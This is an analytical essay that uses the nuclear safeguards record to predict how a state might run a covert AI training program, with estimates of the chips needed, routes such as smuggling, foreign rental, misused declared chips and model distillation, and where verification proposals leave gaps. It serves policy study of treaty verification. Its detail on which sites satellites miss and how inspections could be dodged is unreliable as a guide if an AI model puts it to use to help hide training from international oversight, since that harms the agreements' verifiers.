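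## What the nuclear record predicts for a covert AI program

Inspectors in the Gulf might report ten years from now that hardly any chips had gone missing. It would be tempting to conclude that no state was building dangerous AI in secret. The history of inspected reactors suggests a less comforting argument:

1. Governments seldom divert chips that inspectors regularly check.
2. A government determined to run a covert AI program will get its computing power elsewhere.
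3. So a clean record for inspected chips is little evidence about covert programs.

Most of the evidence on other sources of computing power concerns China, which has a large AI industry and restricted access to the best chips. No international agreement limits the AI models Chinese companies may train, and many of them rented foreign chips legally. The computing power these companies bought shows what a government could draw on for a covert program, but it is not evidence that China's government has one.

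### Testing the argument

Inspected chips would probably stay where they are. No government is known to have secretly taken a bomb's worth of nuclear material while inspectors were visiting regularly, but only seven treaty members sought weapons, too few to rule out a fairly high rate of diversion. A government would also gain less by removing chips than by removing nuclear fuel, because it could train a forbidden model on the chips in the same hall where inspectors counted them.

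The nuclear record supports the claim that a determined state will try to get what it needs elsewhere much better than the claim that it will succeed. All nine states in the earlier comparison took an uninspected route, but only India, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs that way.

Delay also has a different value for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb finished ten years late is still dangerous. An AI model that reached the 2026 standard in 2036 would give its owner little advantage if other developers had kept advancing, but it would matter a great deal if an agreement had held them at the 2026 level.

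If inspectors' accounts list only certain data centers, a clean record shows very little about the rest of the country. If the accounts follow every advanced chip from the factory, they also constrain smugglers, landlords and stockpilers, who all need chips from the same few producers. Uranium inspectors never had that advantage, because a state could mine its own uranium.

### How many chips a large model needs

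The number of chips needed to train a model depends on the total number of calculations, the speed of each chip, and how much of the time the chips are doing useful work:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × share of time in use × seconds)

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 35% utilization is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one H100 does about 3×10²¹ useful operations in 100 days, so training Grok 4 in that time would take about 165,000 H100s.

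Smugglers had brought about four times that much computing power into China by the end of 2025, according to the middle estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Even the low estimate of 290,000 would be enough. But smuggled chips mostly reach many separate buyers, and a large training run needs its chips connected by very fast links. The biggest order by a single broker in Epoch AI's list of cases was for 4,800 chips, so a government would need more than 30 orders of that size. The alleged Super Micro scheme, however, would have supplied about 141,000 H100 equivalents, nearly enough for the whole run, if all its servers reached China.

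The 165,000 figure leaves out failed experiments and the chips needed to use the model afterwards, so a real program would need more. A government could use fewer chips by taking longer (45,000 would be enough if it took a year) or by training a smaller model. In the next table, the operation counts for the two smaller models and the proposed limits come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. The chip numbers use the same assumptions as the Grok 4 calculation.

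| Training run or limit | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5×10²⁶ | 165,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5×10²⁴ | 1,650 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 4×10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| MIRI's limit above which training is banned | 10²⁴ | 330 |
| MIRI's limit above which training needs approval and monitoring | 10²² | 3 |

DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best American models in early 2025. Its entry in the table is less than a hundredth of Grok 4's, so the number of chips a covert program needs depends heavily on which model it aims to match.

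The number also falls over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, a team could match Grok 4 with 10,000 H100s by about early 2028.

### Six routes to computing power

The table compares six routes with the Grok 4 run. The estimate for rented chips comes from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The estimate of China's whole stock comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as reported in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The figure for Chinese-made chips starts from the 572,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, according to *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* in the Vietnamese provincial newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. It assumes each chip had 60% of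 an H100's performance, the rating DeepSeek researchers gave Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

| Route | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Size for China, in H100 equivalents | Grok 4 runs it could support at once | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Heavy water bought through brokers | 660,000 by the end of 2025 | 4 | A dealer, an informer or a customs seizure |
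| Chips rented abroad | None that is close | 1.2 million in late 2026 | 7 | The data center's customer records |
| Permitted chips doing forbidden work | Unreported uranium in a declared reactor | Up to the whole stock, 4.6 million in 2026 | 28 | Gaps in records of chip use, or a whistleblower |
| Home-made chips | India's Dhruva reactor | About 340,000 made in half a year | 2 | Purchases of chipmaking equipment |
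| Chips bought before controls | North Korea's undeclared plutonium | At least 220,000 | 1 | Sellers' old records |
| Copied models | Stolen centrifuge designs | Not measured in chips | – | Unusual use of the original model |

The rows overlap, since the whole stock includes smuggled, rented and home-made chips, so adding them up would count many chips more than once.

### Smuggled and rented chips

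Epoch AI's smuggling estimate assumes that journalists and investigators have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips. Nobody has measured that rate for chips, so Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many buyers in China make little effort to hide their purchases, since selling restricted chips is legal there. Chinese government documents collected in the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, show universities in six cities buying restricted American hardware.

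A covert state program would not publish its tenders, so these sources would miss the most important buyer. Investigators would have a better chance abroad, among the smuggler's suppliers and shippers, as they did with Libya's centrifuges. Black-market prices can also give a rough signal. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026. Rising prices suggest that chips have become harder to get, though they could equally reflect higher demand.

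Rented computing power has no close nuclear equivalent, because a government can train a model on chips in another country and download the result, whereas plutonium made abroad would have to be physically shipped. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and about a third of what Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced models. These figures are uncertain, since ChinaTalk's earlier estimate, from April 2026, put the share of the total at more than a third.

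Rented chips are a large source of computing power, but their owner can cut off a customer within minutes. About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI has traced to sites with probable Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk. A government that wanted secrecy would also have to run its code on machines in a foreign country. A renter's dependence on the owner resembles Taiwan's reliance on American reactor fuel, and a threat to cut off supply could work here too.

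The American government was slow to use that leverage. In August 2026 officials were still working out how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The November rule requires a license for data centers that rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies, and Nvidia has set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all of the visible rented computing power that Chinese companies could use for advanced training. It calculates that, by the end of 2028, each additional tenth of the rented total that the rule stops would delay China's access to a given level of computing power by slightly more than a month.

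Several gaps could reduce that effect:

- The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States.
- Middlemen may be able to rent chips in other countries without revealing who will use them.
- Chips used only to recommend content need no license. DayOne, the company behind the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a firm that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

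Even a rule about who may rent chips would require officials to check whether a chip was ranking videos or training a model. The Carnegie Endowment adds that it is legally difficult to define an export when the customer receives a service and the chip stays where it is.

### Permitted chips doing forbidden work

For a state with a large AI industry, the simplest way to run a covert program would be to use chips it had already declared. In the nuclear cases, scientists who irradiated unreported uranium in declared reactors mostly made a few grams of plutonium. Misused chips could contribute far more to a covert program, because they are identical to the ones it would want.

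Inspectors could try to check this by accounting for chip time, much as they account for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. They would add up the work a data center's chips could have done in a year, subtract the work its operator can prove, and ask whether the remainder would be enough to train a forbidden model. The Grok 4 run takes 165,000 chips for 100 days, or 16.5 million chip-days. That is about 1% of the 1.7 billion chip-days a year that China's 4.6 million H100 equivalents provide. National accounts with a 1% error, which is what the IAEA expected for plutonium at reprocessing plants, could not reliably detect the run.

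Separate accounts for each site would work much better. At a data center with 500,000 chips, the same run would take 9% of the year's capacity, which would be hard to pass off as measurement error. Site accounts would work less well if the training were spread over several places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of around 5,000 chips may be able to train a large model together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

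A state could also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. The IAEA assumes that a prepared state would need one to three months to turn spent fuel into metal for a weapon. A million H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 16 days if all of them were used at once. Using that many chips on one run would be difficult, but other governments would still have little time to respond.

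### Home-made chips

Kemp's argument that ordinary engineers can build a basic centrifuge doesn't apply to advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, identifies printing equipment and memory as the hardest bottlenecks.

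Memory may now be a tighter constraint on China than processor manufacturing. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the Chinese company CXMT has begun producing a type that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022. Only about a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The state-backed chipmaker SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, also has little spare capacity.

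Estimates of Huawei's output seem to conflict because they measure different things. Huawei says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that it can't meet demand even there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Báo Hà Tĩnh's figures put Nvidia ahead in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 chips to Huawei's 572,000. Epoch AI expects all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia sells worldwide.

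Forecasts of market share are an even poorer guide. UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But their share would rise if Nvidia sold fewer chips there, even if Chinese factories made no more.

Even so, half a year of Huawei's output could support about two training runs like Grok 4's, if the chips worked well together. DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the work. If that succeeds, the main remaining limit will be how many chips China can make.

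Like most nuclear export controls, the chip controls probably only cause a delay. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* forecasts the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese firms. With strict enforcement, the ratio doubles in 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly but falls to 5 if production grows fast. Under looser controls, it falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030. Because the ratio could be 5 under either policy, China's success in making chips could matter as much as American enforcement.

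Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other critics of chip export controls argue that the controls push China towards self-reliance. The nuclear record partly supports this argument, since Iran began enriching uranium to 20% after talks about foreign fuel for its research reactor stalled. But China had been trying to make its own advanced chips long before the controls, so they probably sped up a policy it would have followed anyway.

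A factory making advanced chips would be hard to hide because it needs specialized equipment from a handful of foreign companies, a very large building and thousands of skilled workers. China could more realistically hide where the chips go after they leave a known factory. Foreign sales records wouldn't help inspectors track those chips, so inspectors would need to count them as they leave the factory.

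### Old stock and copied models

Any agreement would begin with millions of chips already in use. Inspectors faced the same problem in North Korea in 1992, when they could show that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing.

The initial count of AI chips is poor. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centers holding only about 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. They think further work would trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for about six training runs the size of Grok 4's.

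Some of the old stock in China is legal. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to meet earlier American rules. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large stocks of better Nvidia chips. Many H200s seem to be in Hong Kong because China's government has in effect blocked their import to favor domestic chips.

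Stockpiled chips lose value much faster than plutonium. Half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and North Korea could use fuel that had been in storage for eight years. Eight-year-old chips still work, but they use far more electricity per calculation than new ones. If new chips stopped reaching a covert program, its old stock would fall behind within a few years, at least while chipmakers kept improving their products.

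A state can also reduce its need for chips by copying a model. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions. The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold American advantage in computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. This inference is rough because cheaper talent or better algorithms could also explain part of the difference. China rejects American accusations of malicious distillation.

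Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would save even more. Pakistan still needed more than ten years to turn stolen centrifuge designs into a bomb, but a government with stolen weights would already have the finished model and would need chips only to run it, not to train it.

A covert program could catch up by copying existing models, but it would still need its own computing power to pass everyone else. American companies have recently made distillation harder, and they can look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions. Theft of weights is probably harder to notice, because the original stays in place.

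### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material. Each is a separate item with its own identity, like a fuel assembly, so inspectors would avoid the measurement errors that occur at reprocessing plants. But there are roughly a hundred times as many frontier AI chips as there are significant quantities under IAEA safeguards, and the chips change hands far more often.

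Nuclear material leaves traces that chips do not. Wipe samples revealed South Korea's plutonium experiment years after it ended, and Baker notes that radiation makes uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track. An inspector can't tell from an empty server room which model its chips trained. The main physical signs of a working data center are its electricity use and heat, and both disappear when the chips are turned off.

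Satellites can detect large data centers from their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. The Grok 4 run would draw about 16 times as much, so it would probably be visible if all the chips were in one place. Their figure comes from a single study, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They also think inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

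Governments might also try unusual sites, such as underwater data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect. It is also unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale a frontier model needs.

Finding a secret data center would reveal less about its purpose than finding a secret nuclear plant does. The IAEA's Board can treat a hidden reprocessing plant as strong evidence of a plan to make weapons, because a state has few innocent reasons to hide one. Companies have many lawful reasons to run a large data center, and even to keep its location secret, so inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing, which satellites can't show.

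Inspectors' greatest advantage is that advanced AI chips have few suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory they need. By contrast, at least half a dozen countries could sell a reactor by the 1970s. A state without its own chip industry has fewer ways to get advanced AI chips than Pakistan had to get centrifuge parts. The main exception to this advantage is China, which has both the industry and the money to replace foreign suppliers.

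### What the verification proposals leave uncovered

In 2023 Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. He wanted researchers to develop ways of checking chips without exposing companies' secrets, and governments to start a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. He pointed out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had grown out of weaker ones.

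Baker focused mostly on chips that inspectors already knew about. He also relied on the record of comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the strongest nuclear system, which had no known major failures. But the Protocol has had few real tests, so its clean record doesn't show that a similar system would find hidden chips.

The later proposals pay more attention to undeclared sites. The entry for the Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025), follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the "six layers" RAND working paper, covers the use of thousands of chips over several months.

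| Proposal | Main method | How it would find undeclared sites | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | Checks built into chips, confirmed by inspection | Not its main concern | Nobody has yet developed secure and affordable ways to inspect chips |
| Oxford report, 2025 | Inspections, chip tracking, monitoring devices | Satellites, aircraft, electricity records, whistleblowers, human sources | Does not assess how small a site these methods could find |
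| "Six layers" paper, 2025 | Three technical layers and three that rely on people | Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with satellites in support | States could get around the technical layers without much more research |
| MIRI, Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips from the factory | Many methods, but with less reliance on them than on tracking | Training across several sites, better algorithms, years of research still to do |
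| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Limits on training, with chips gathered in monitored sites | Intelligence, police, surprise inspections, electricity records, whistleblowers | Governments lack the political will, and progress in AI could make the limits too high |

Baker and Kulp's paper gives the clearest answer about undeclared sites. It separates checking declared work from proving that nobody has hidden a data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. Three of its verification layers use the chips' own security features, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can use any of these. The search for hidden sites therefore falls mainly to the three layers that rely on people, especially national intelligence agencies, and Baker and Kulp call the effectiveness of all three "unclear."

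This division fits the nuclear record closely. Seals and cameras protected declared material fairly well, while spies, defectors and exiles exposed the secret plants. The chance of detecting a covert program is hard to estimate, because intelligence agencies don't publish the programs they missed.

The MIRI papers propose ways to reduce the need for this search. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, because hidden data centers may be hard to detect and companies can spread training over many places. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement starts. But the search becomes harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail before the other parts of the system. They also found that two of the eight proposals had no method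 for finding hidden sites.

The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. On the assumptions used for Grok 4, 16 H100s would need nearly six years to reach the level at which the treaty bans training, but only three weeks to reach the level at which it requires approval. So the limit works well against banned training but poorly against unreported training below the ban. It could also be demanding to enforce, because that would mean looking for equipment that is worth about half a million dollars and could fit in a small room.

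A covert program might also do its most valuable work on algorithms, using relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on such research, including a group aimed at covert projects, and considers how much they would intrude on privacy. Nuclear safeguards are little help here because inspectors never found a way to monitor what scientists knew.

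None of these methods determines what happens after a discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze the response, but in North Korea the response failed even though detection worked.

### Conditional predictions

If governments that still want foreign chips accept regular inspections, inspectors will probably find few chips missing without a good explanation, perhaps fewer than one in a hundred a year. This prediction assumes that buyers are deterred by their need for more chips as well as by fear of detection. G42 and Humain are the only two buyers on such terms, so finding that either had secretly moved several thousand chips would be enough to disprove the prediction.

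If inspectors check only listed data centers, a covert program will mostly use chips they never see or declared chips that stay in place. If a program were exposed and most of its chips had been taken from inspected sites, that would be strong evidence against this prediction and suggest that the record of inspected nuclear material is a poor guide to chips.

The first public evidence of a large covert program will more likely come from an insider, a seller's records or an intelligence agency than from a count of chips. This prediction may soon be tested, because Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips. It would be wrong if location signals or routine inspections uncovered the first large case before anyone received a tip.

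If the United States enforces its rental rule and blocks most smuggling, a Chinese covert program would probably lose between several months and two years, but would not have to stop. This estimate is too pessimistic about controls if Chinese companies fall more than two years behind, or if CXMT still cannot produce much usable memory in 2028. It is too optimistic if a V5 model trained entirely on Huawei chips matches the best American models.

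If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, then around 2028 satellites will stop being a reliable way to find a program aiming at Grok 4's level. The estimate would move later if analysts consistently found sites with about 1,000 chips in a blind test, or if evidence showed that small training runs had stopped catching up with large ones.

Exposure alone probably won't stop a covert program run by a government that has already lost most of its foreign trade. Iraq in 1990 and North Korea in 2003 both went ahead with their nuclear programs when they had little left to lose. There would be good reason to doubt this prediction if even one heavily sanctioned state had shut down such a program because other governments discovered it.
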